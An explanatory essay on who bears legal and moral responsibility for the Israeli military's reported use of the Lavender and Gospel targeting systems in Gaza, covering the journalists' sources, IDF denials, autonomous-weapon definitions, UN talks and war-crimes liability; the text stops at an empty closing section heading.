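# Accountability for AI-assisted targeting in Gaza after the Lavender and Gospel reports

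## What the reports said the systems did, and what the Israeli military disputes

On 7 October 2023 militants led by Hamas attacked southern Israel, killed around 1,200 people and abducted about 240. In the war in Gaza that followed, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used software to help choose what and whom to bomb. Two of the programs, the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) and Lavender, became widely known through investigations by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. Both are AI decision-support systems, which analyse data and make recommendations, such as a target, that a human then accepts or rejects.

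The investigations revived an old argument about who is responsible when a program recommends a target, an officer approves it and the bomb kills the wrong people. It could be the officer, the commander who set the procedure, the people who built the program, the state or nobody. Philosophers and lawyers call the last case an accountability gap, in which unlawful harm occurs but no person can fairly or legally answer for it. Whether Gaza is such a case depends first on what the programs did and how people used their output, and the IDF and Abraham's sources disagree on these points.

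Abraham published the first investigation, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, on 30 November 2023, after speaking to seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. The second, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), followed on 3 April 2024. Its sources were six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI-generated targets. Abraham shared their accounts with the Guardian before publication. The sources for both investigations are anonymous. Fortune (2024) reported on the Lavender story but said it could not verify the officers' accounts.

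### The Gospel and the supply of targets

The Gospel recommends buildings as targets. On 2 November 2023, the IDF's spokesperson publicly described it as a system that uses automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". Abraham's sources said that its recommendations include the private homes of suspected members of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. A former officer said that a human looks over each target before an attack but need not spend much time on it.

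The best-known figure for the speed-up comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff. He told the Israeli news site Ynet in 2023 that the military had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new "machine" had produced 100 in a day. He was comparing a slow year with the 11-day war of May 2021, so the figures do not describe the war that began in 2023. He was also crediting a whole organisation, the Targets Administrative Division, which the army set up in 2019 with hundreds of officers and soldiers as well as AI.

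The IDF says it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day. The rate was roughly 136 a day in 2021 and between 103 and 122 a day in the 51-day war of 2014. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the air force ran out of targets with military value in those earlier wars, but it did not in 2023. The counts don't show how many of the 15,000 targets came from the Gospel.

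### From a phone record to a strike

Lavender marks people, and according to +972 Magazine, the army came to depend on it because of a change in policy. In earlier wars, only senior commanders were "human targets", people the air force could kill at home with civilians nearby, and officers built the case against each one by hand. After 7 October, the army put every member of Hamas's military wing in that category, whatever their rank. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members and did not know who they were.

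According to the sources, the process begins with mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The developers gave Lavender data on known militants, and the software then looked for the same characteristics in everybody else. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Nobody outside the military knows which characteristics counted. In 2021, the commander of Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that reportedly built Lavender, published a book about this type of machine under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S." Its examples of characteristics include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months, but it is unclear whether Lavender used those. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, points out that a model with crude enough criteria would give very little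 indication of whether anyone is a lawful target.

Someone had to choose the score above which a person became a target. B. said that on days when targets ran short, officers attacked at a lower threshold, under pressure from superiors who shouted for more. The often-quoted figure of 37,000 marked people is the size of the list at its peak. At times a broader definition of "Hamas operative" added police officers and civil defence workers.

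About two weeks into the war, the sources said, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90 per cent belonged to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence behind them. For junior suspects, the only remaining check was for an officer to confirm that the person was a man, often by listening to a voice, on the reasoning that the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B., one of the sources, said this check took 20 seconds.

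The name then went into a tracking program such as "Where's Daddy?", which followed thousands of people at once and alerted an officer when a target entered his family home. The army preferred to strike there because he was easier to find. One source recalled adding about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative when the pace of attacks dropped. For junior targets the army used unguided bombs, which are cheap and bring down the whole house.

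The last check before a strike was a limit on expected civilian deaths. The Gospel investigation had already described a setting called "Collateral Damage 5", which let officers strike any target whose file listed five or fewer expected civilian deaths. The Lavender sources said the limit was 15 or 20 for a junior militant in the first weeks, and more than 100 on several occasions for a senior commander. B. said the limit for junior militants fell to five after a week and later rose again. The predictions came partly from software that, according to +972 Magazine, miscounted the people in each house. Sometimes the bomb fell when the target was not at home, because nobody had checked in real time.

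The six accounts are inconsistent about timing, which affects how far they can be relied on. The sources say Lavender's lists received blanket approval about two weeks into the war. But an officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions. Another source said the tracking of everyone on the list began some weeks later, as ground troops entered Gaza. If E. is right, strikes on homes based on barely checked names lasted only a short time.

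### What a 20-second check can catch

If the reported 10 per cent error rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of them. Checking the full list at 20 seconds a name would take about 206 hours, which ten officers could finish in three seven-hour shifts each. Spending an hour on each name would take 180 times as long.

The 206 hours of review would catch very few of the 3,700 people wrongly marked, because a check for a male voice removes women but passes every man, militant or not. B. said that most mistakes arose when an operative had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. The sources said the system also wrongly marked militants' relatives, people who shared an operative's name and nickname, and police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants.

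*Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*, an article on the law of targeting that uses Lavender as its example, divides the targeting process into three parts that can be used to sort such errors: legal qualification (who counts as a lawful target), classification (whether this person fits), and identification or location (whether this phone or house is that person's). Treating a civil defence worker as a fighter is a mistake of qualification. Flagging a cousin because of suspicious calling habits is a mistake of classification, and targeting a phone that is in the wrong hands is a mistake of identification. Listening for a man's voice catches these errors only when the wrong person happens to be a woman.

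One explanation for such a minimal check is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, suggests a mix of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets and fatigue. B.'s account points more towards the pressure, because B. described a protocol that did not ask for the check, rather than officers who mistakenly skipped it because they trusted the machine too much.

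The figure of 3,700 is only an illustration. A sample of several hundred names gives an approximate error rate. With 300 names, a measured rate of 10 per cent is compatible with a true rate of roughly 7 to 13 per cent, or between 2,400 and 5,000 people. The measured rate also applies only to the threshold in force when staff drew the sample, and lowering the threshold adds people with lower confidence scores.

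The 10 per cent error rate depends on what the checkers counted as correct. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. If the checkers shared that loose definition, they would have counted civil defence workers as correct identifications, and the share of marked people whom the law protects would be higher than 10 per cent. Being marked did not always lead to a strike, because an attack also required a located target, a house within the limit on civilian deaths and an available bomb. An officer called C. described moving on from a cancelled strike with another 36,000 names waiting.

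### The military's reply

The IDF bases its answer on international humanitarian law, the law that governs how wars are fought, and three of its rules matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. It sets no numerical limit because the military advantage varies by target. Precautions in attack require the attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target and limit civilian harm before striking. Israel has not joined the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which sets out all three rules, but they also bind states as customary law. In response to a query from the New York Times, the IDF (2024) said that its directives instruct commanders to apply them.

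In response to questions about Lavender, the IDF told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one, and that the questions referred to "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and in the IDF's own, stricter directives. The spokesperson told +972 Magazine much the same, denied that a kill list existed, and said that the military assesses expected advantage and civilian harm for each target and does not attack when the harm would be excessive. In a general statement on its data technologies, the IDF adds that other professionals review the intelligence after the analysts, that a commander makes the final decision on operational, humanitarian and legal grounds, and that further precautions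 follow the approval.

Much of this is compatible with what Abraham's sources said. The IDF admits that it has software that speeds up producing targets, that a database of the kind in question helps analysts incriminate people, and that it estimates civilian deaths before a strike. Abraham's sources never claimed that Lavender launched an attack by itself. The two accounts conflict on whether the independent examination took place, and on whether officers weighed civilian harm case by case or applied a preset number.

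The IDF's answer about the examination of targets describes what its directives require. Officers under pressure can ignore a directive, or a superior can waive it, so an accurate statement of the rules does not establish what happened in October 2023. The sources' accounts may also be incomplete, since they could be right about their own operations rooms but unaware of checks made elsewhere.

The military's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a terrorist is the hardest to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, "Col. Yoav", the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, described a predictive tool that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. The army had first used it in 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", the colonel said, according to footage that +972 Magazine obtained, before stressing that people make the decisions. The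 colonel did not name Lavender.

### New testimony in *NAZA*

Abraham returned to the subject with Rachel Szor in *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. It premiered at the Venice Film Festival on 10 September 2026, and the Guardian, which produced it, put it online for free on 7 December. In +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), the directors write that they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers. One describes clearing hundreds of strikes knowing that a family was going about its evening, with a television on or a baby crying. Another speaks of "mass killing on an industrial scale", according to Balmer's Reuters report, *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (2026). A third alleges that commanders approved a strike they expected to kill around 500 civilians.

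This additional testimony is not wholly independent of the earlier accounts. The directors say they had already published some of the interviews in their earlier investigations, so the 24 may include some of the original six. Much of the testimony also concerns orders and permitted death tolls, and reveals little about the software.

On 1 October the IDF gave a seven-point response, which Ben Kimon (2026) sets out in full in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. It said that AI has never independently selected targets, that only authorised intelligence officers identify them, and that operational commanders decide whether to strike. It now named Lavender, describing it as a database that assists analysts and not a list of approved targets. It denied ever planning a strike expected to kill anything close to 500 civilians, and said that binding directives never gave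 automatic permission to endanger a fixed number, such as 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander. Shapiro (2026), in *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify*, reported that the IDF also complained that the filmmakers had not put their allegations to it before release.

The IDF's main objection is that the interviewees saw only part of the targeting process. A military official told i24NEWS (2026) in September that the process has seven stages and that the interviewees all served in the first. According to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026), the Guardian disputes this, saying that some interviewees took part in several stages, including final approval, and that it checked their accounts against leaked classified documents and investigations of individual strikes.

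The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* raises a different objection. It points out that in Abraham's own reporting, B. said permission to bomb a marked man was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage". That is correct, and retellings of the 20-second check often omit it. But counting the civilians around a target does not establish whether the target was correctly identified.

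Outsiders cannot resolve most of these disputes. Details remain scarce because Israeli intelligence is so heavily classified, as RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* warned early on. The IDF has not released the number of civilians and combatants killed in the disputed strikes or, i24NEWS notes, how often officers overrode an AI tool's recommendation. The override rate would be especially informative. If one name in ten was wrong, analysts who really examined every name should have rejected about a tenth of the list, far more than if they had only listened for a man's voice.

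The number of people who died because of the systems' recommendations is unknown. Abraham's sources spoke of thousands, but that is their judgement rather than a count. Gaza's health ministry recorded about 15,000 deaths in the first six weeks, but that total covers every kind of attack. The army had also widened the class of human targets and raised the limits on civilian deaths at the same time. Nearly half of the targets it bombed in the first five days, 1,329 of 2,687, were what it calls "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings, and the sources trace those to a strategy older than either program. Attributing a death to Lavender or the Gospel would require knowing whether the army would have bombed that house anyway.

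### The accountability gap before Gaza

The argument that machines could leave nobody to blame is much older than these systems. *Killer Robots* (2007), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, contains its best-known version. Sparrow argued that a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it, and he considered who that could be when a weapon chooses its own targets. In his view, the programmers are not to blame if they warned of the weapon's limits and could not foresee what it would do. He thought it unfair to blame the commander, whose orders do not determine whom the weapon attacks, and senseless to punish the machine, which cannot suffer. He concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

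Human Rights Watch made the legal case in *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. It argued that a machine cannot have mens rea, the state of mind, such as intent or knowledge, that a crime requires. A commander would be guilty in clear cases, such as sending out a robot to kill civilians, but would usually escape liability for an attack that nobody could predict. Civil suits would be difficult because armed forces and their contractors have legal immunity, and because it is hard to prove a defect in such a complex product. The organisation called for a ban.

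Sparrow and Human Rights Watch were writing about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. Abraham's sources describe a process in which people lowered the threshold, set the number of civilians who could die, and typed 1,200 names into a tracking program because the day was slow. B., who listened for the male voices, claimed to have had "zero added value as a human".

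## Whether a system that recommends targets is an autonomous weapon

Lavender and the Gospel fall outside the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon because a person approves each target before an attack. Under those definitions, any approval, however brief, is enough, and most of the disagreement is about whether a brief approval should be.

### Who selects, who strikes and who intervenes

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It describes semi-autonomous weapons as those meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Their software may find, track and prioritise possible targets, provided the operator decides which to engage.

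The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) similarly defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. According to its 2021 position, a person activates the weapon, which strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile". The user therefore doesn't choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

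The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems has worked on a third definition. Its *Rolling text*, a December 2025 draft, covers combinations of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in.

In the US directive on autonomous weapons, selection means deciding which targets to engage, and software can propose candidates without making a weapon autonomous. Under that definition, the officer who approved each of Lavender's names did the selecting, as did whoever reviewed the Gospel's recommendations. Lavender did select in the everyday sense, since it picked suspected militants out of most of Gaza's population.

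Neither program applies force. "Where's Daddy?" comes closest to the sensor trigger in the ICRC's definition, because a phone's arrival at a house triggered an alert, but the alert went to an officer. The officers also had a name and an address, which the user of an autonomous weapon may not have, though they might not have known why the software had picked that name.

Under the UN draft, a system can still be autonomous if an operator sets the parameters of its targets in advance. Choosing Lavender's threshold score would therefore not have been enough to take it outside the definition, but the approval of each name was enough, and so was the later decision to strike. None of the three definitions sets a minimum for how long the person must look or how much they must know, so on a literal reading 20 seconds is enough.

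"Server in the Sky", drone software that Haaretz reported on in 2026, is closer to the boundary. It detects and classifies targets, which amounts to the "identify" step in the UN draft. The remaining steps determine what kind of weapon the drone is. If an operator decides which of the detected objects to attack, the drone is semi-autonomous under the US directive. If the drone can attack without that decision, it is arguably autonomous even when its crew normally confirms each strike, because both the directive and the UN draft cover what a system *can* do.

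In a drone of this kind, removing the human might take only a change of settings or a lost radio link. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) discusses weapons whose software takes over the last part of an attack after they lose contact with their operators. Lavender could not become an autonomous weapon so easily, because somebody would first have to connect it to a weapon.

### How much the human approval should count

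The Israeli military says that people make the decisions, which would make the programs aids to intelligence work and put them outside the debate about autonomous weapons.

Even the Israeli military's critics agree that Lavender and the Gospel are not autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that campaigns for a treaty on such weapons, said so in April 2024, although it said both systems raised concerns about automation bias and the loss of human control over force. Its judgment carries some weight because it had an obvious incentive to count the most notorious example available as an autonomous weapon. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) still puts Israel's conduct in Gaza under "military AI more broadly" and gives Ukraine as its example of autonomous weapons in use.

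Other organisations criticised the programs on different grounds. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) described tools that "help determine who or what to attack", and the organisation warned that faulty data and rough approximations could lead to breaches of the rules on distinction and precautions. Richard Moyes, head of the British organisation Article 36, told the Guardian in December 2023 that the widespread flattening of Gaza's urban areas contradicted claims of precision. In its 2024 report on contemporary armed conflicts, the ICRC discussed decision support in general terms, separately from autonomous weapons, and wanted human judgement preserved in decisions that put lives at risk.

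The military is right about the definitions, but some arguments from the weapons debate still apply to its programs. Wood and colleagues distinguish decision support from autonomous weapons and warn that criticisms of one do not always transfer to the other. Sparrow's argument applies poorly because it concerns a commander whose orders do not determine whom the weapon attacks, and in Gaza, officers approved people by name. The worry that people will defer to a machine is more relevant, since the sources dispute how much the humans really decided. Wood and colleagues also list automation bias and a reduced ability to "meaningfully control" military systems among their concerns about decision support.

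A stricter view is that a system is autonomous in practice if a human approves its targets in name only. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) counted a supervised robot as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. Article 36, which popularised the phrase "meaningful human control", argued in 2016 that someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, has no substantive control. The work on Lavender's lists, as B. describes it, was very close to this.

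Classifying a system by how carefully people review its output works poorly. The same program could be an autonomous weapon on one shift and not on the next, so nobody could know before deployment which rules applied to it. By the same reasoning, a human informant's list would become an autonomous weapon if an officer approved it without reading it. People also made other decisions after a name was approved, including the decision to strike, though the sources say that preset numbers governed much of the process.

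The view is much stronger as a standard for human control, because if any click counted as intervention, a state could avoid the rules on autonomous weapons by adding an approval button.

The day after the Lavender story, Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey, who both work on the law of military AI, argued on Opinio Juris that decision-support systems need their own regulation and had been neglected because attention had focused on autonomous weapons. The diplomatic record supports the claim of neglect. The UN experts held 30 days of formal meetings on autonomous weapons between 2024 and 2026, yet neither the December 2025 draft nor the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) mentions decision support.

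It is less clear that the focus on "killer robots" drew attention away from targeting software. States that oppose binding rules for weapons that fire by themselves are unlikely to have welcomed rules for intelligence software. Campaigners have also tried to keep the subject broad. Stop Killer Robots wants states to discuss human control across "a wide scope of systems", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, counted "AI in the targeting cycle" as autonomous weapons technology in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

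Separate rules would also be hard to draft. Militaries have used decision-support systems since the 1970s, and the category includes software that only sorts sensor data. A workable rule would have to single out programs that nominate people or buildings for attack and specify how someone must check each nomination. Separate rules still seem the best of the three approaches. Abraham's sources described a blanket approval, a falling threshold for selecting targets, and a check that could catch a mistake only when the target was a woman. People caused all of these failures, so a definition that requires the absence of people will not cover them.

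### What the label would change

The ICRC's proposed limits apply only to autonomous weapons, so they do not cover Lavender or the Gospel. If the two programs counted as autonomous weapons, the limits would rule out much of their reported use. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC asked states to ban autonomous weapons whose target profile represents people, and Lavender's score is a profile of that kind. The ICRC also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to striking objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks and radars, because other objects can regain their protection before the strike. Its example was a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then goes back to carrying passengers. A family home is not military by nature either, so this restriction would rule out strikes on the private homes among the Gospel's recommendations.

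The demand for meaningful human control could also cover systems that recommend targets, depending on its wording. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the November talks, called on states to preserve such control "over the use of force", which easily covers the decision to bomb a house that software has suggested. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS was narrower, calling for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over autonomous weapons, with limits on the number of engagements, realistic testing and measures against automation bias. Several of these safeguards would have been useful to an office working through Lavender's list, but the draft did not apply there.

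Whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon matters less for legal reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. That wording can cover a program that is neither autonomous nor a weapon. Israel has not joined the Protocol, so it has no treaty obligation to carry out these reviews, and lawyers disagree about whether customary law imposes the same duty. The United States has not ratified the Protocol either but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

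Whether targeting software is a means or method of warfare is disputed. The scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued that legal reviews should extend to decision-support systems. Against this, one can compare Lavender to a map or a satellite photograph, which informs an attack without being part of it, and no state reviews every map. But the comparison no longer holds when officers adopt the output without examining the intelligence behind it. The software, the threshold and the approval procedure together then look like a method of choosing whom to attack.

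Serious reviewers of Lavender would have asked how the error rate changed with the threshold and why the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry. They might still have cleared the program, because a tool that is wrong one time in ten can be lawful if analysts verify its suggestions properly. The reviewers would therefore have had to examine the verification procedure as well as the software, and to look again when officers lowered the threshold. The UN draft recommends a fresh review after any significant change to how an autonomous weapon identifies or selects targets, and the same reasoning applies to Lavender.

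### The talks in Geneva and New York

The UN negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The expert group adopted its final report in September 2026. The text still refers to human control and judgement, but according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes that weakened it. The final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. A United Nations transcript of a later meeting records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

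Israel wanted a narrower definition. The December draft had described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components, which, read loosely, might treat a targeting program, a phone tracker and an aircraft as a single system. In the September session, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, Israel's delegate said new wording about components that "operate together" met several of its concerns about the phrase's "potentially broad scope". The delegate also welcomed the addition of "with lethal force". Neither version would have covered Lavender as the sources described it, because the process included human approval.

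The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom counted 76 states in favour of opening negotiations on binding rules by September, up from just over 40 when the year's first session began in March. The CCW's review conference ran from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. Its president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, announced that the parties had agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. The New Indian Express reported that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". According to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), around 100 countries had backed legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement did not settle the instrument's legal force. The work concerns lethal autonomous weapons, so it will not cover decision support unless states widen its scope.

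The UN General Assembly in New York discusses military AI in general on a separate track. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on the subject, led by the Netherlands and South Korea. The resolution affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, a category broad enough to include Lavender and the Gospel. But it is not binding and gives no specific rules for checking a recommended target. A further resolution in 2025 provided for informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026.

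The State Department says the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in 2023, covers decision-support systems. States that endorse it commit to training personnel against automation bias, testing their systems and taking steps such as legal reviews. Israel had not endorsed it by November 2023, a month into the war. The declaration creates no legal obligations, but endorsement would have given critics a published standard to hold the Israeli military to.

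## When analysts and commanders are liable for relying on a recommendation

An army breaks the law of war if it neglects its duty to verify targets, but a court can convict an individual for attacking the wrong person only if that individual had the state of mind that a war crime requires. Most of the supposed accountability gap consists of unlawful attacks in which no one had that state of mind.

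### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify a target. Governments generally take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible at the time, given humanitarian and military considerations. The Protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. These duties still apply when software supplies the name. The officer needs reasonable grounds to believe that the person is a lawful target, and a high score from the software is only one piece of evidence.

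The amount of checking required depends on the target. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, explains in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that an officer can verify a rocket launcher very quickly, but that verifying a suspected fighter who is not in a firefight takes far more effort. Lavender's targets required this greater effort because the army preferred to bomb them at home.

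Lack of time is a weak excuse for failing to verify targets, because nothing obliged the army to attack as fast as software could supply names. Asaf Lubin, a law professor and former Israeli intelligence analyst, suggested in Arab News that the number of targets made proper verification impossible. It would certainly have been slow, since 200 analysts working eight-hour shifts would have needed about 23 days to check 37,000 names at an hour each. But the army created that time pressure itself.

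The duty also begins before any officer sees a name. According to *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*, the military can reduce the risk to civilians when it decides how to classify people and which characteristics to use. For Lavender, that could have meant leaving out habits that many civilians share in wartime, or remeasuring the error rate whenever someone lowered the threshold.

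An average error rate is a poor guide to whether any one name is correct. A list of 37,000 names could be 90 per cent correct overall if 30,000 were right 95 per cent of the time and the other 7,000, with scores near the threshold, were right only about 69 per cent of the time. An officer would then have much weaker grounds for bombing a man in the second group than the average suggests. The law sets no minimum percentage, but an officer who knows only the average cannot tell how strong the evidence is against a particular man.

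### Why two legal analyses of Lavender disagree

Schmitt concludes that using the Gospel or Lavender is not inherently unlawful. In his view, the systems can help analysts find intelligence they would otherwise miss, and failing to use them might in some circumstances breach the duty to take precautions.

Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, reached the opposite conclusion in "Automating civilian harm", a paper for the 2026 FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They argue that Lavender's use leads to systematic violations of international law. In the German version of an interview about the paper, *Automatisierte Todeslisten* (2026), they call for such systems to be shut down immediately.

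The two analyses start from different accounts of what Lavender does. Schmitt describes a database that analysts consult about people already under suspicion, with no predictive function and no list of people to kill as its output. In the English version of their interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Woodcock and Rehak describe software that scores everybody in Gaza and marks everyone above a threshold as a target.

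Rehak identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning, in which the training data contain a few confirmed militants but no confirmed civilians. The developers therefore need a separate check of how often the software marks civilians by mistake.

They also differ on what happens after an analyst accepts a name. Schmitt assumes the IDF carries out the later reviews it describes, including one by a planning cell with legal advisers, so he treats the reported 20-second check as one step among several. If the only remaining checks were those Abraham's sources describe, on the man's sex and the number of civilians nearby, they could not have made up for the unread intelligence.

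Neither side has inspected the system. Schmitt writes that he has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses it, and he calls +972 Magazine's accounts "exceptionally troubling" if taken at face value. Rehak relies partly on the same reporting. If the Israeli colonel's 2023 lecture on ranking suspects was about Lavender, it fits Woodcock and Rehak's description of the software better.

If the facts are as Abraham's sources describe, Schmitt's own standard leads to much the same result as Woodcock and Rehak's. Hearing a man's voice does not give officers reasonable grounds to believe that he is a militant, and an army that could have examined the intelligence but did not has failed to do everything feasible. The breach would be the rule that let officers skip that examination. A ranking used only to decide which files analysts read first would be much easier to defend.

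### The analyst's honest mistake

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), lists the war crimes that the court can try. The list includes intentionally directing an attack against civilians, but not failing to verify a target. Palestine joined the treaty in 2015. Israel has not joined and disputes the court's jurisdiction over its soldiers.

Article 30 of the Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends an act if they mean to do it, and intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events. Scharf and Bazzy (2026) note in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* that recklessness and negligence are usually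 not enough for international crimes.

Suppose an analyst trusts Lavender's high score for a civil defence worker and approves him as a target. The analyst meant to help kill a militant and did not know that the man was a civilian. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it removes the mental element of the crime, which this one does. Article 32 does not say that the mistake must be reasonable, although Scharf and Bazzy ask whether the analyst's reliance on the software was. Even a careless belief defeats the charge if the analyst really held it, so a prosecutor can use the carelessness only as evidence that the analyst did not hold that belief.

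That defence fails if the analyst suspected the truth and approved the name without caring, provided that the court accepts recklessness as enough for guilt. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did so in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo, but the ICC's Statute is stricter. The defence is also weaker if the analyst knew that the man worked in civil defence and thought that made him a lawful target, because the Statute excuses mistakes of law much less readily than mistakes of fact.

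At the reported 10 per cent error rate, an analyst who approves 100 names can be almost certain that at least one is wrong, yet may honestly believe each time that the man is probably a militant. The analyst therefore lacks the necessary knowledge if the prosecutor must prove the charge separately for each strike, but not if the court considers all 100 approvals together, because the analyst knew that some civilians would be killed as targets. No court has decided which approach applies to a list produced by software.

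Charging the analyst may also misplace blame, because someone else usually decides to strike. Research cited by Bo in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* found that people kept blaming pilots for accidents even as automated systems took over more of the flying. The officer with 20 seconds to check a name is in a similar position, because he is the human closest to the mistake but did not write the rule that made it likely.

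### Commanders and "digital subordinates"

Commanders can be liable on a lower standard. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or "should have known" about them in the circumstances and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The crimes must also result from his failure to control those forces properly. For civilian superiors, such as ministers, the prosecutor must show that they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

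A commander cannot avoid liability by not asking. Scharf and Bazzy stress that commanders have a duty to seek out information reasonably available to them. According to the NZ Herald, a former senior military official said that reports to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate whether intelligence came from analysts or from AI. The newspaper also reported that an internal audit had found that some Arabic-processing systems misunderstood key slang. Any leader who knew of the audit had a reason to ask where an unmarked report came from, which would weaken any plea of ignorance. The leaders could also have changed the format of the reports.

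Scharf, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, and Bazzy want courts to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". A commander's duty to train subordinates would mean testing the system and correcting its biases. The commander would also have to monitor its output and step in when it went wrong. The duty to discipline would apply to the people behind the system, since punishing software is pointless. The proposal would also count some developers, operators and procurement officers as commanders. Its main attraction is that prosecutors could rely on a "should have known" standard and would not have to prove that anyone meant to kill civilians.

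Article 28 is hard to apply to AI because it makes a commander responsible for crimes that his forces commit, and software cannot commit a crime without mens rea. Scharf and Bazzy themselves write that AI lacks the capacity for agency or intent. If Lavender marks a baker as a militant, it has made an error but has not committed a crime for which the commander could be held responsible. The legal scholar Alessandra Spadaro raised this objection in the title of her 2023 article on autonomous weapons, *A Weapon is No Subordinate*.

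A commander is liable under Article 28 only if a subordinate committed a crime. The prosecutor must prove that crime but does not have to name or convict the subordinate. If the analyst made an honest mistake, he committed no crime, so the commander is not liable under Article 28.

Scharf and Bazzy hope that judges will adapt the existing doctrine without new rules. That would be hard at the ICC, because Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, such as by treating a program as a subordinate, and requires them to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. States could amend the Statute or create an offence of negligently launching an unlawful attack, and the duties Scharf and Bazzy propose would be a useful start for drafting one. National law can already go further, since many countries, including Israel, punish causing death by negligence.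 However, prosecutors rarely apply such offences to decisions made in combat.

### Whether humans leave the same gap

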